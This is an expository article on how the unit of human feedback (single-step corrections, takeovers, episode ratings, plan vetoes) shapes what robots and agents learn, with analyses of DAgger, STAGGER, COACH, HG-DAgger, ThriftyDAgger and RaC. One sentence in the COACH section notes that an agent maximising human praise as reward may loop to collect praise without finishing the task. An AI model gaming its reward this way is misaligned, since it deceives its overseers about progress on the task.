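# How the granularity of human intervention shapes what an agent learns

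## Four units of human feedback

In machine learning, the granularity of human feedback is the length of behaviour that one human signal refers to. A person training a robot or software agent can correct a single action, take the controls for a while, grade a whole attempt, or reject a plan before the agent carries it out. These signals can all teach the same task, but they differ in how precisely they locate a mistake, how much work they take and how often they are wrong, so agents that learn from them can end up behaving differently.

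People give agents feedback because it is hard to write down what they want as a formula. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what numerical goal would suit a household robot or a car on a busy street, and warn that agents exploit badly specified goals. Feedback lets a person refine the goal while the agent is learning.

### The agent and how it learns

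An agent observes its surroundings, acts, and observes again. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard vocabulary for this process. The state is the description the agent receives at each step, and the action is what it does next. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one complete run of the task, and a trajectory is the record of its states and actions, in order. The horizon, H, is the number of steps in the episode.

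For example, a robot might pack a lunch box in 100 moves, so H = 100. The task has four subgoals: put in the sandwich (moves 1 to 25), the yoghurt cup (26 to 50) and the fruit (51 to 75), then close the lid (76 to 100). The state at each move consists of camera images, joint angles and perhaps touch readings. The action is the next movement of the arm and gripper.

The theory adds a reward, a number R(s, a) that measures how good it is to take action a in state s. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over the episode, R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_H, a_H). A discount factor often shrinks the later terms.

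The two broad ways for an agent to learn a policy are imitation learning and reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, the agent receives examples of the right action and learns to reproduce them. The simplest version is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on recorded expert actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent has to try alternatives, compare the results and shift towards the better ones, because nobody supplies the right action (Barto, 1995).

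Both kinds of learning can use human feedback. A correction is one more example to imitate. A rating can be used as the reward or to train a reward model. This second model learns to predict the person's judgements and then scores the agent's behaviour automatically. Kaufmann and colleagues reserve the term reinforcement learning from human feedback for methods in which human judgement is the only source of the goal.

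### One tipped cup, four signals

At move 38 the robot grips the yoghurt cup badly, by the rim. Nothing looks wrong until move 44, when the cup tips. The overseer (the person who watches the agent and corrects, rates, vetoes or takes over from it) notices at move 46, eight moves after the mistake.

A *stepwise correction* is the action the overseer would have taken in one state. For move 38, the overseer tells the robot to close the gripper around the body of the cup. The overseer has to review a recording to give this correction, because by move 46 the cup is already on its side and a live correction can only address that.

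In a *takeover*, the overseer controls the agent for several steps and then hands control back. Suppose the overseer takes control at move 47, rights the cup, sets it in the box and hands control back after move 50. The robot now has four examples of how to rescue a tipped cup and a hint that something went wrong earlier, but no example of what to do in the state it faced at move 38.

With an *episode rating*, the overseer gives one score, pass/fail mark or comparison for the whole run. A "fail" means the robot's 100 moves, taken together, were not good enough.

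A *plan veto* comes before any of this. The robot proposes a sequence of subgoals (sandwich, cup, fruit, lid) and the overseer rejects it, with or without offering a replacement, perhaps because the fruit would end up on top of an open yoghurt. The veto can prevent that accident but not the bad grip, because the plan doesn't specify grips, so the cup would still tip even if the overseer approved a good plan.

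A *segment* is any consecutive part of the run that is longer than a step and shorter than the episode. An overseer who marks moves 26 to 50 as bad gives the robot less information than a stepwise correction would, but much more than marking the whole run "fail" would.

Even the most precise of these signals, pointing to move 38, identifies when the mistake happened but not why. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same accident, a gripper that closes without securing a cup, and notes that the event "records an outcome, not its cause". The robot may have had an outdated estimate of where the cup was, chosen an unsuitable grasp, or moved too late. To find out which, an engineer needs evidence from the robot's own components.

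### Length and content

It is easy to run together two properties of a signal. One is how long a stretch it covers. The other is whether it is corrective, so that the agent learns what to do instead, or evaluative, so that the agent learns only how good its behaviour was. Either kind of content can go with any length:

| Stretch | Evaluative signal | Corrective signal |
|---|---|---|
| One step (move 38) | "That was a bad grip." | "Grip the cup round its body." |
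| Segment (several moves) | "You handled the cup badly." | The overseer takes over and stows the cup. |
| Episode (moves 1 to 100) | "Fail." | The overseer packs the whole box as a demonstration. |
| Plan (before move 1) | "No." | "Put the fruit in first, then the cup." |

In practice, people mostly use a few of these cells. Corrections tend to cover short stretches because showing the right action takes effort, and few people will do it for 100 moves when one was wrong. Ratings tend to cover long stretches because giving one mark for a whole run is easy. An experiment that compares "corrections" with "ratings" therefore usually compares the top right of the table with the third row on the left, which changes both the length of the stretch and the content of the feedback. If the robot learns faster from the corrections, we can't tell whether the shorter stretch or the richer content helped.

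In published summaries, the type of feedback and its granularity are closely linked. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents built on language models, lists type and granularity as separate dimensions. Yet it describes evaluative feedback and coarse feedback in nearly the same terms, the first as easy to collect but less specific and the second as simple for the user but less precise. It calls corrective feedback "often fine-grained" in its table. Celemin and colleagues rank kinds of feedback by how much information they contain, with demonstrated corrections at the top and preferences between runs at the bottom. These two kinds differ in content, and usually in length as well.

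A cleaner test holds one property fixed. To isolate length, an experimenter could compare good/bad marks on single moves with good/bad marks on whole episodes. To isolate content, they could compare marking move 38 "bad" with giving the right action for that move. Research on language models comes close to the first design when it compares process supervision (feedback on each intermediate step) with outcome supervision (feedback on the final result only).

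An agent can infer from "do B instead of A" that B is better than A, but it cannot work out B from "A was bad". *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) presents a general theory of this sort of inference. It models every human signal as a choice c from a set of options, and maps each option to a trajectory ψ(c) that the robot could follow. The probability that a person picks c is proportional to exp(β · r(ψ(c))), where r is the reward the person has in mind for a whole trajectory and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The robot then infers which rewards would make the observed choice likely. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) adopts this scheme and models a correction as a "localized comparison" between the improved run and the robot's own.

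The off switch is the simplest signal. Suppose the overseer presses it at move 46 of a 100-move episode. Jeon and colleagues interpret the press as a choice between two complete trajectories: the run so far followed by standing still until the end, and the run the robot was about to complete. Both contain the same first 46 moves, so if the reward is a sum over steps, those moves cancel out in the comparison. The robot can conclude that carrying on would have been worse than stopping, but it can conclude nothing about the grip at move 38. The moment when a person intervenes, the stretch of behavior the signal refers to, and the step that caused the trouble can all be different.

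### Granularity among the other properties of feedback

The fullest of several attempts to classify human feedback is *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), which surveys 141 papers and identifies nine dimensions. One dimension is temporal granularity, which has four values: a single state (or state and action), a segment, an episode, and the agent's entire behaviour. Metz and colleagues stress that these are points on a spectrum. Another dimension, intent, covers the difference between evaluative and corrective signals. A person may intend to evaluate, instruct or describe (with a general rule, for example), or may not intend to give feedback at all, as when someone grimaces at a robot's cleaning.

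Granularity and intent are independent in their formal definition. Feedback assigns a value to a target, which is a set of states and actions. Granularity determines how many steps the target contains. Intent affects whose actions are in it: the agent's own if the person is evaluating, or the person's preferred ones if the person is instructing.

The remaining seven dimensions include whether the person volunteers the feedback or answers a query, whether the judgement is absolute or relative to another run, and whether it concerns behaviour the person has seen. Two experimental conditions that seem to differ only in length can also differ in any of these.

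Kaufmann and colleagues, who build on an earlier version of that framework, use six attributes. One is again granularity, which can be step, segment or episode. Longer stretches give the person more context and cover more behaviour per judgement, but leave the agent to work out what mattered. Shorter ones are much easier to learn from but "often impractical or tedious for humans to provide". They add that critique, a judgement of good or bad, can be given at any granularity, as the left-hand column of the table above shows.

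The two surveys classify corrections differently. Metz and colleagues say that a correction typically covers a small number of steps. Kaufmann and colleagues classify both corrections and takeovers as "episode" feedback, because a person usually has to observe the whole episode to improve it. The first survey measures what the signal refers to, while the second measures what the person has to watch. It seems better to use "granularity" for the stretch that the signal refers to, and to count the watching as effort.

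Kaufmann and colleagues also distinguish takeovers from corrections made after a run ends. The agent can compare a later correction with the complete original run, but after a takeover it can only estimate what would have happened otherwise. After the takeover at move 47, for example, no one can know whether the robot would have rescued the cup by itself.

A plan for the lunch box covers all 100 moves, as an episode rating does, so length cannot distinguish a plan veto from an episode rating. The two differ in timing. Zou and colleagues classify feedback by whether it arrives before, during or after execution, and they place the critique of plans before execution, where it can prevent serious errors but requires input from the user up front. A veto also concerns subgoals, which describe the task more abstractly than individual movements do.

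Some papers use "granularity" to mean the level of detail in a judgement. In *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), for example, separate scores for correctness and format count as finer than one overall score. In this report, both would be episode ratings if they cover a whole episode.

### Credit, effort and noise

The units can be compared by three standards. *Credit assignment* means finding out which steps caused a good or bad judgement. It is hard because, as Barto observed, evaluative feedback generally judges the consequences of everything the system has done so far. In the lunch-box run, a verdict of "fail" leaves 100 moves that could be the cause. A bad mark for the second subgoal leaves 25. The takeover at move 47 leaves the 46 moves before it, and an algorithm that assigns the fault to the most recent ones will pick moves 44 to 46 and miss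 the grip. A stepwise correction at move 38 leaves one. Jeon and colleagues also suggest asking people directly, by having them pick out the best stretch of a given length within a run.

*Overseer effort* includes the three things Metz and colleagues count: mental load, time, and the knowledge a person needs to respond at all. To label every move, the overseer must make 100 decisions and know the right action each time. DAgger, the best-known algorithm for learning from stepwise corrections, originally required a label for every state visited. A pass/fail mark takes one decision, and someone who could not operate the robot can make it by looking into the finished box. A veto requires reading a list of four items. In a takeover, the overseer steers for only four moves but has to watch all the others in case they go wrong.

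*Label noise* is error in the signal itself, which may be wrong, late or inconsistent. In the model of Jeon and colleagues, β controls the amount of noise. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at large β they almost always pick the better option. The amount of noise also depends partly on the unit. Suppose the agent makes a bad move at move 38, the overseer presses a "bad" button at move 46, and the algorithm attaches the mark to move 46. The label is wrong for that single step, but it would be correct for moves 26 to 50 or for the whole episode. A longer unit allows for slow reactions but makes credit assignment harder.

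Corrective signals can also be wrong. Steering a humanoid robot by remote control is difficult, so *ROVE* (2026) treats human takeovers as data of mixed quality. Celemin and colleagues argue that a wrong correction has a predictable effect, so the overseer can notice the mistake in the agent's behaviour and outweigh it with correct ones. A mistaken punishment is harder to undo because it steers the agent away from a good action without indicating another, and the overseer may need many further signals to bring the agent back.

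## Correcting single steps

The main reason to correct an agent step by step is that behaviour cloning trains a policy only on states the expert visited, but the policy has to act in states its own actions lead to. Stepwise corrections can cover those states, but they take more effort from the overseer than recording demonstrations does, and people make them less accurately than they perform the task.

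### How errors compound

If an expert always grips the yoghurt cup by its body, none of their recordings shows the cup hanging by its rim. A robot that grips the rim by mistake then has no example to copy, so it is likely to make another mistake and end up even further from anything in the recordings.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound on the damage. Suppose a task has H steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the cloned policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits. Its expected total loss then exceeds the expert's by at most H²ε. The bound is quadratic in H because the first mistake can happen at any step and can increase the loss at every later step.

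With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the lunch-box robot has about a one in ten chance of making a mistake during a run. If the first mistake ruins everything after it, it spoils about 50 moves on average, so the expected loss is about 5 moves per run (the bound allows 10). If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the expected loss would be 0.1 moves per run. For some problems, the loss does grow with the square of the horizon.

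More recordings of an expert may not help an agent that learns by copying. Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart by copying a person's joystick movements. Extra laps of human driving did not reduce falls per lap, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., the player they trained by copying an expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings never showed Mario right next to one.

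### DAgger

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed, collects expert labels in the states that the learner reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and the algorithm trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The current policy runs the task.
3. The expert gives the action they would have taken in every state of that run.
4. The algorithm adds these pairs of states and expert actions to all the earlier ones.
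5. It trains a new policy on the whole collection and goes back to step 2.

After the last round, the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation. The expert can choose some of the actions during the early runs, because early policies make mistakes that lead to states better policies will never reach. This made little difference in the Mario experiment. The average distance per stage was 3,030 with a gradual handover and 2,980 with an immediate one, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. On the kart track, DAgger's policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

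The guarantee for DAgger depends on recoverability, μ, which is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert acts from then on. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward from state s if the agent takes action a and the expert takes every later action. Then μ is the largest value of Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, a) over all states, actions and time steps. If the expert can rescue any tipped cup in four moves, tipping one loses about 4 units of reward. If the yoghurt runs over everything, the mistake may lose the reward for all the remaining moves.

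DAgger finds a policy whose expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most μHε_N plus a constant. The proof switches control from the expert to the learner one step at a time. Each of the H handovers adds at most μ to the expected cost, and only when the learner and the expert disagree. The bound is linear in H if μ stays small, but in the worst case μ is as large as H and the bound is quadratic again.

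The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, a number of rounds roughly proportional to μH and, in its simplest form, unlimited runs per round. Its error rate, ε_N, also differs from the ε in the cloning bound. ε_N is the error of the best single policy on all the states the learner visited during training, including the messy ones. If those states are hard to learn, ε_N can be much larger than ε.

*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulation in which DAgger never converges to the expert's performance. A point mass has to reach a goal, and it becomes four times heavier in one region of the plane. The expert never enters that region, so a linear policy can copy the demonstrations well. DAgger's early policies stray into it, and the algorithm then tries to fit one linear rule to two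 different kinds of expert behaviour.

The same authors also compared the two methods on 100 random grid worlds with a simulated expert. DAgger beat cloning when the learner was a linear classifier too simple to represent the expert's policy, but the two performed almost equally well when the learner was a deep decision tree that could represent it.

### Counted by trajectories, interaction has no general advantage

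Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a general result in the same direction. They assume that the expert is deterministic, that the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R, and that the learner chooses from a finite set Π of policies that includes the expert's. The cloning algorithm minimises the logarithmic loss, which is the sum of log(1/π(a|s)) over the recorded pairs. After n expert trajectories, with probability at least 1 − δ, the cloned policy falls short of the expert by at most

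8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The horizon H appears only through R. If each step is worth up to one point, R = H and the shortfall is linear in H, as in DAgger's bound.

The proof counts trajectories instead of steps, using the probability that learner and expert disagree at least once in an episode. They take the same actions until their first disagreement, so this probability is the same whichever of them is in control, which removes the problem of the learner's unfamiliar states. A disagreement reduces a trajectory's reward by at most R, and minimising the logarithmic loss makes trajectories with disagreements rare at a rate that doesn't depend on their length. The H²ε bound still holds, but it assumes a given error rate, whereas Foster and colleagues work out how many demonstrations are enough to make the errors small.

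They also prove that interaction cannot do better in general. In one problem with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and μ = 1, every algorithm, interactive or not, has an expected shortfall of at least a constant times H/n. Their experiments fit the theory. The scaled shortfall of cloned policies did not grow with the horizon in a simulated walking task or in the Atari game Beamrider, but it did grow when the task was to close brackets in the right order, where longer sequences need a more complex expert.

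Interaction can still help in particular problems:

- If the learner has a separate policy for every time step, a version of DAgger replaces R with μ in the bound. Almost all practical systems share parameters across steps, however.
- The expert's behaviour may be very complicated at one step while mistakes there are easy to repair at the next. DAgger can learn the repair from a few episodes, but cloning has to learn the complicated step.
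- If the set of policies does not include the expert's, the shortfall can depend on the horizon again.

Foster and colleagues themselves expect interaction to help in practice, but for reasons that depend on the problem.

### Counted by states, it can win

Foster and colleagues count an expert's labels by trajectory, so labelling all 100 states of a run counts the same as labelling just one of them, though it takes more work. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead. They point out that in the two-state problem behind the lower bound, the agent never leaves its starting state, so labelling the whole trajectory gives no more information than labelling one state.

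Their algorithm, STAGGER (state-wise DAgger), runs the current policy, draws one state at random from the run, gets the expert's action for that state and updates the policy immediately. After N labels it has N policies. To perform the task, it picks one of them at random and uses it for the whole episode. If the learner has B candidate policies, then with probability at least 1 − δ the result falls short of the expert by at most

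μH · (log B + 2 log(1/δ)) / N.

To compare STAGGER with cloning at equal cost, let C be the cost of an interactive label relative to that of one recorded pair of state and expert action. Li and Zhang expect C to be at least 1, since the expert has to respond to the learner's states. N interactive labels cost as much as CN recorded pairs, or CN/H trajectories. With that many trajectories, the cloning bound gives a shortfall of about RH · log B/(CN), compared with μH · log B/N for STAGGER. STAGGER therefore has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ.

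Suppose every good move in the lunch-box task earns one point, so R = 100, and the expert can recover from any single mistake with a loss of at most 5 points, so μ = 5. The break-even price ratio is then 100/5 = 20. With H = 100, log B = 10 and N = 10,000, and leaving out constants and the δ term, STAGGER's bound is 0.5 points. The bound for cloning is 10 points if interactive labels cost the same as recorded ones (C = 1), 0.5 if they cost 20 times as much, and 0.25 if they cost 40 times as much. If mistakes were harder to repair, with μ = 50, the break-even ratio would fall to 2.

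These figures are guarantees, and either method may do better. The theory also leaves out the cost of runs. STAGGER needs a new run for every label, so in this example the robot would have to start packing 10,000 times. That is trivial in a simulator, but with a real robot the runs could easily cost more than the labels.

Li and Zhang tested the algorithms on four simulated bodies in the physics engine MuJoCo (Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker), with episodes of 1,000 steps and a trained neural network as the expert. STAGGER often needed far fewer labels than cloning to reach a given performance, and on several tasks it matched or beat cloning with half as many. The gains were larger on the harder tasks than on Ant and Hopper.

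#### One state, a whole run or a batch

TRAGGER is a version of DAgger in which the expert labels every state of each trajectory. Its bound is 2R · (log B + 2 log(1/δ))/N, where N is now the number of trajectories. The bound holds even when mistakes are not recoverable, but it only matches the bound for cloning.

STAGGER and TRAGGER use the same kind of label, so comparing them isolates the effect of how the labels are spread over runs. On Ant and HalfCheetah, TRAGGER needed many more labels than STAGGER, and in many cases it did worse than plain cloning. Early policies soon reach useless states and stay in them, and TRAGGER uses up to 1,000 labels on such a run before updating. On Hopper and Walker the gap was smaller because the simulator ends the run when the body falls, which prevents most of the useless states. In a small artificial problem, the two algorithms performed almost identically.

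Li and Zhang suggest labelling a batch of states per run, for example 50, and report comparable results from their earlier work with such batches. This is probably more sensible when a person does the labelling, because someone who has watched a run to understand one state can label a few more with little extra effort. The robot also has to make fewer runs.

#### Starting from demonstrations

Many projects already have some recorded demonstrations. WARM-STAGGER first discards every candidate policy that disagrees with them, then runs STAGGER on the rest. Its guarantee is roughly the better of the two separate guarantees, although the part from the demonstrations can be looser than the guarantee for plain cloning.

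It can also do much better than either. Li and Zhang describe a problem in which an agent drives along the edge of a cliff, where any mistake is fatal. Now and then the agent drifts onto a safe slope, where a mistake takes it to a rest area. It stays there for the rest of the episode unless it has learned the way out.

- Cloning never learns the way out of the rest area, because the expert never goes there. It has to learn the right action on nearly the whole slope instead.
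- STAGGER starts with no knowledge and keeps falling off the cliff, so it gathers labels for the edge very slowly.
- WARM-STAGGER learns the edge from the recordings and needs only a few interactive labels to learn how to leave the rest area.

If the problem has S states, WARM-STAGGER matches the expert at a total cost of about S + C, ignoring logarithmic factors. Cloning can still be far from the expert at a cost of about HS, and STAGGER can be at about HSC.

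On the MuJoCo tasks the benefit was smaller. When an interactive label and a recorded pair used the same amount of the budget (C = 1), WARM-STAGGER performed about as well as STAGGER. When an interactive label used twice as much as a recorded pair, WARM-STAGGER outperformed both other methods, provided the share of the budget used for recordings was well chosen.

### When a person supplies the labels

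The expert in Li and Zhang's experiments is a network that gives the right answer in any state. For a person, labelling single steps is harder than performing the task, because someone labelling a recording has to imagine the effect of an action that the robot will not take. A person driving the robot sees at once what each movement does and adjusts the next one.

Laskey and colleagues measured the difference with ten students, who taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. In one condition they then gave 40 more, and in the other they used a mouse to label 40 of the robot's own runs while watching them on video at half speed. Policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for policies trained partly on labels.

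The researchers then asked five of the students to demonstrate the task and afterwards label their own demonstrations, trying to reproduce the movements they had just made. The correlation between the labels and their real movements was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending or retracting the arm. The students evidently knew how to do the task, so most of the error came from the way they had to express their movements. The labelled runs also included awkward states that called for more complex manoeuvres, which may explain part of the gap in success.

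Random errors alone would be less of a problem. When Laskey and colleagues gave the learner a random label 30% of the time in one of the grid-world tests, DAgger and cloning both still reached the expert's performance, though they needed more data. A consistent bias does not average out. If an overseer always turns the wheel too far, more labels will only teach the car more reliably to turn too far.

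In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues studied such biases in a driving simulator. Participants watched prepared drives, some good and some bad, and turned a steering wheel to show what the car should have done. The wheel had no effect on the car, so they couldn't see when they had turned it far enough. The researchers computed the correct steering for each drive and used it to measure how much each person over- or under-corrected and how early or late their corrections were.

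A network trained on data from 76 people predicts the error in a label from the labels just before and after it and from a learned description of the person's style, then corrects the label. Forty-two new participants first labelled the same drives so that the network could learn their style. Their corrected labels were 37.6% better. These participants also used three methods to teach a car to reach a target. With corrected labels, the car reached the target 2.1 times as often as with ordinary DAgger and 2.6 times as often as with cloning. The advantage over DAgger was larger for people who responded late.

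Even without correction of the human labels, DAgger's car ended up slightly closer to the target than the cloned one, the reverse of what Laskey and colleagues found with their robot arm. Uncorrected labels can evidently be better or worse than extra demonstrations, depending on the task and the interface. MIND MELD also requires practice tasks for which someone can compute the right answer. Alternatively, the overseer can take over control and see the results of their actions.

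### Marking single steps as good or bad

A person who can't say what the right action was may still be able to say that the last one was bad. But MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) note in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that people typically give this feedback 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it had made another 6 to 24 decisions by the time the feedback arrived.

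TAMER, a method by Knox and Stone, divides each mark a person gives among the recent steps, according to a probability distribution over the person's delay in responding. It trains a model to predict the mark a person would give each action in each state, then always chooses the action with the highest predicted mark.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm of MacGlashan and colleagues, changes the policy directly. It first assumes a fixed delay of d steps. It then spreads the mark backwards with an eligibility trace, a running record e of recent actions in which older ones fade. At each step the algorithm updates the trace and then the policy's parameters θ:

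e ← λe + ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a), for the state and action d steps ago

θ ← θ + α · f · e

Here f is the person's mark, α is the learning rate, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the trace fades. A positive mark makes the recent actions more likely, a negative mark makes them less likely, and without a mark the policy doesn't change.

If the overseer presses "bad" at move 46 of the lunch-box run, with d = 2 and λ = 0.9, move 44 gets full weight. The faulty grip at move 38 gets 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, which is less blame than any of the five harmless moves in between. The trace makes up for the overseer's slow reactions, but not for the delay before a mistake's effects become visible. COACH can keep several traces with different values of λ, and the trainer chooses how far back a mark should reach.

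#### The same action can earn praise or blame

TAMER also assumes that a given action in a given state always deserves the same feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with online participants who trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing certain tiles. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, tolerably or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third round, the dog took the same tolerable route for every group.

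Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The first step of the third round got an average of 9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been tolerable and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. The step was the same for all three groups, so people were judging whether the dog had improved.

COACH treats a mark as an estimate of the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Here, unlike in the definition of μ, Q is the expected reward if the agent takes action a and then follows its own current policy, and V is the expected reward if it follows that policy from the start. Suppose three actions lead to total rewards of 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of 5, and deserves praise, when the agent always takes the worst action, but it has an advantage of −5 once the agent has learned to take the best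 one. The best action then has an advantage of 0, which fits people's tendency to stop praising what the agent already does well.

This makes old marks less useful than old corrections. DAgger can keep every correction it receives, because the expert's action in a given state stays the same while the learner improves, whereas praise for a mediocre action may be out of date within minutes. MacGlashan and colleagues report a case on their robot in which TAMER unlearned a behaviour as the trainer's praise tapered off. If an agent instead treats marks as ordinary rewards to maximise, it may find a loop of actions that repeatedly collects praise without finishing the task.

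COACH learned five behaviours on a small wheeled robot from noisy camera features, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended it to learning from raw pixels in Minecraft. MacGlashan and colleagues argued that COACH converges to a local optimum if people's marks follow the advantage. But *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally with such marks, and with marks that express the immediate reward or the target policy. It also proved that a modified version, episodic COACH, converges with all three, so the designer doesn't need to know in advance which kind of mark a new trainer will give.

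## Taking over for several steps

A takeover produces a short demonstration that starts from a state the agent reached. Like DAgger, it supplies expert behaviour in the agent's own states, but the overseer sees the result of each action before choosing the next. The designer must decide who starts a takeover, when the agent gets control back, which steps enter the training data and how much weight the human steps carry.

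### The overseer decides when to step in

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the overseer decide when to take and return control. Like DAgger, its algorithm, human-gated DAgger, repeatedly runs the policy, adds the new human data to the old and retrains. The overseer watches each run, takes control if the agent enters a state that looks unsafe, and keeps control until the agent is safe again. The algorithm records observations and actions only while the overseer has control. In the lunch-box run, it would record the overseer's four moves but not the robot's 96, even though most of those were fine.

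Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Every method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 human actions and then received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or cloning. On a real car with simulated obstacles, its policy never crashed or left the road. DAgger's policy crashed once and left the road once, and the cloned policy crashed once and left the road six times. The real-car test covered only five obstacle layouts, so Kelly and colleagues treat the result only as a reason for more testing.

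The version of DAgger in this comparison made a weighted random choice at every step between following the driver and following the policy, so a driver could turn the wheel and nothing would happen. Kelly and colleagues suspect that this felt like a lag in the steering and made the drivers' labels worse. DAgger's results became unstable in the later rounds, when the car followed the driver less often, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

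### What a continuous stretch adds, and what it repeats

Suppose an obstacle stands between the robot's arm and the lunch box, and the arm can go round either side. An overseer who labels isolated states may choose left in one state and right in the next. Both labels are correct, but a policy that averages them drives the arm into the obstacle. In a takeover, an overseer who starts left will normally keep going left. The robot also carries out the whole manoeuvre, so the record shows whether it works.

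Many robot policies also need consecutive actions because they predict a chunk of future actions at once to keep movements smooth. The policies in *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) predict the next 100 actions, or a little over three seconds of movement. One corrected action is too short to be an example of such a chunk, but a takeover can supply many examples.

But these examples overlap heavily, because neighbouring steps show almost the same scene and all the steps follow from the same mistake and choice of manoeuvre. In survey statistics, if n measurements come from one cluster and any two of them have correlation ρ, they provide about as much information for estimating an average as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent measurements. With ρ = 0.2, 50 steps from one takeover count as about 5 independent steps, while ten takeovers of 5 steps each count as about 28.

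These figures illustrate only the direction of the effect, because training a policy differs from estimating an average. In Li and Zhang's simulations, labels spread over many runs also taught much more on some tasks than the same number of labels from a few runs. It therefore makes sense to count takeovers as well as steps when judging how much data a robot has received.

### Automatic calls for help

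HG-DAgger works only if the overseer watches all the time and reacts quickly. In robot-gated methods, software monitors the run and calls the overseer when necessary. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, base the call on two quantities:

- *Novelty* measures how unfamiliar a state is. The algorithm trains several policies on different random samples of the human data and calculates how much their proposed actions vary.
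- *Risk* is 1 − Q(s, a). Here Q(s, a) is the estimated chance of reaching the goal if the robot takes action a in state s and then continues alone, with a discount for goals that are further away.

The robot stops and calls the overseer if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. Novelty alone would miss some dangerous states. For example, the gripper closes on the cup in every lunch-box demonstration, so that moment is familiar, but a small error there can ruin the run. Risk alone would not be enough either, because the estimate of Q is unreliable in states far from the training data.

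The designer chooses a target rate of calls, such as 1% of steps, and the algorithm sets each threshold at the value that only the top 1% of visited states exceed. Control returns to the robot only when its proposed action is close to what the overseer is doing and its risk is below the median for the states it has visited. This rule is stricter than the one for calling the overseer, and the gap between them stops control from flipping back and forth, which would take up the overseer's attention.

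In a simulated task, a robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. The policy trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for cloning with a similar amount of extra human data. ThriftyDAgger's overseer also supplied about 44 actions per successful training episode, compared with 20 for HG-DAgger. The takeovers were rarer but lasted roughly 50 steps each instead of 14. ThriftyDAgger's higher success rate therefore may not be because its software chose better moments for takeovers than the person using HG-DAgger did.

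The amount of human data can't be the whole explanation, though. Without the novelty test, the overseer still supplied 35 actions per episode, but the policy succeeded in only 49 trials. Without the risk test, the overseer supplied about 8 actions per episode, and the policy also succeeded in 49 trials. Hoque and colleagues then trained a surgical robot to route a cable, with similar amounts of human control under both methods. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger in 10, which is too small a difference to be conclusive.

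### Going back before going forward

An overseer who takes over from a robot usually tries to finish what it was doing. After the yoghurt cup tips, that means rescuing it from an awkward position, and the robot then has to learn a difficult skill from a few examples in unfamiliar states. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, ask the overseer to go back first. RaC stands for recovery and correction, and it has two rules:

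1. Every takeover starts with a recovery, which returns the robot to a familiar state, and continues with a correction, which completes the current subtask from there.
2. The episode ends as soon as the takeover does.

Suppose the overseer takes over at step t. Their actions are a recovery if they lead to a state like those that full demonstrations reach before step t, and a correction if they lead to a state like those that demonstrations reach later. In the lunch-box task, the overseer would recover by standing the cup on the table and lifting the gripper away, then correct by gripping the cup by its body and putting it in the box. The run would end there, with the fruit still on the table.

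A recovery undoes progress, so an overseer who was only trying to finish would often skip it. Hu and colleagues argue that recovery is worth teaching because it is easier to learn than the subtask. The cup can stand almost anywhere on the table before a new attempt, but it has to end up in one place in the box. Recovery also lets the robot try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and recovery always works, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.6, three attempts raise the chance of success from 60% to about 94%. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but a robot that misjudges the cup's position may well make the same mistake each time.

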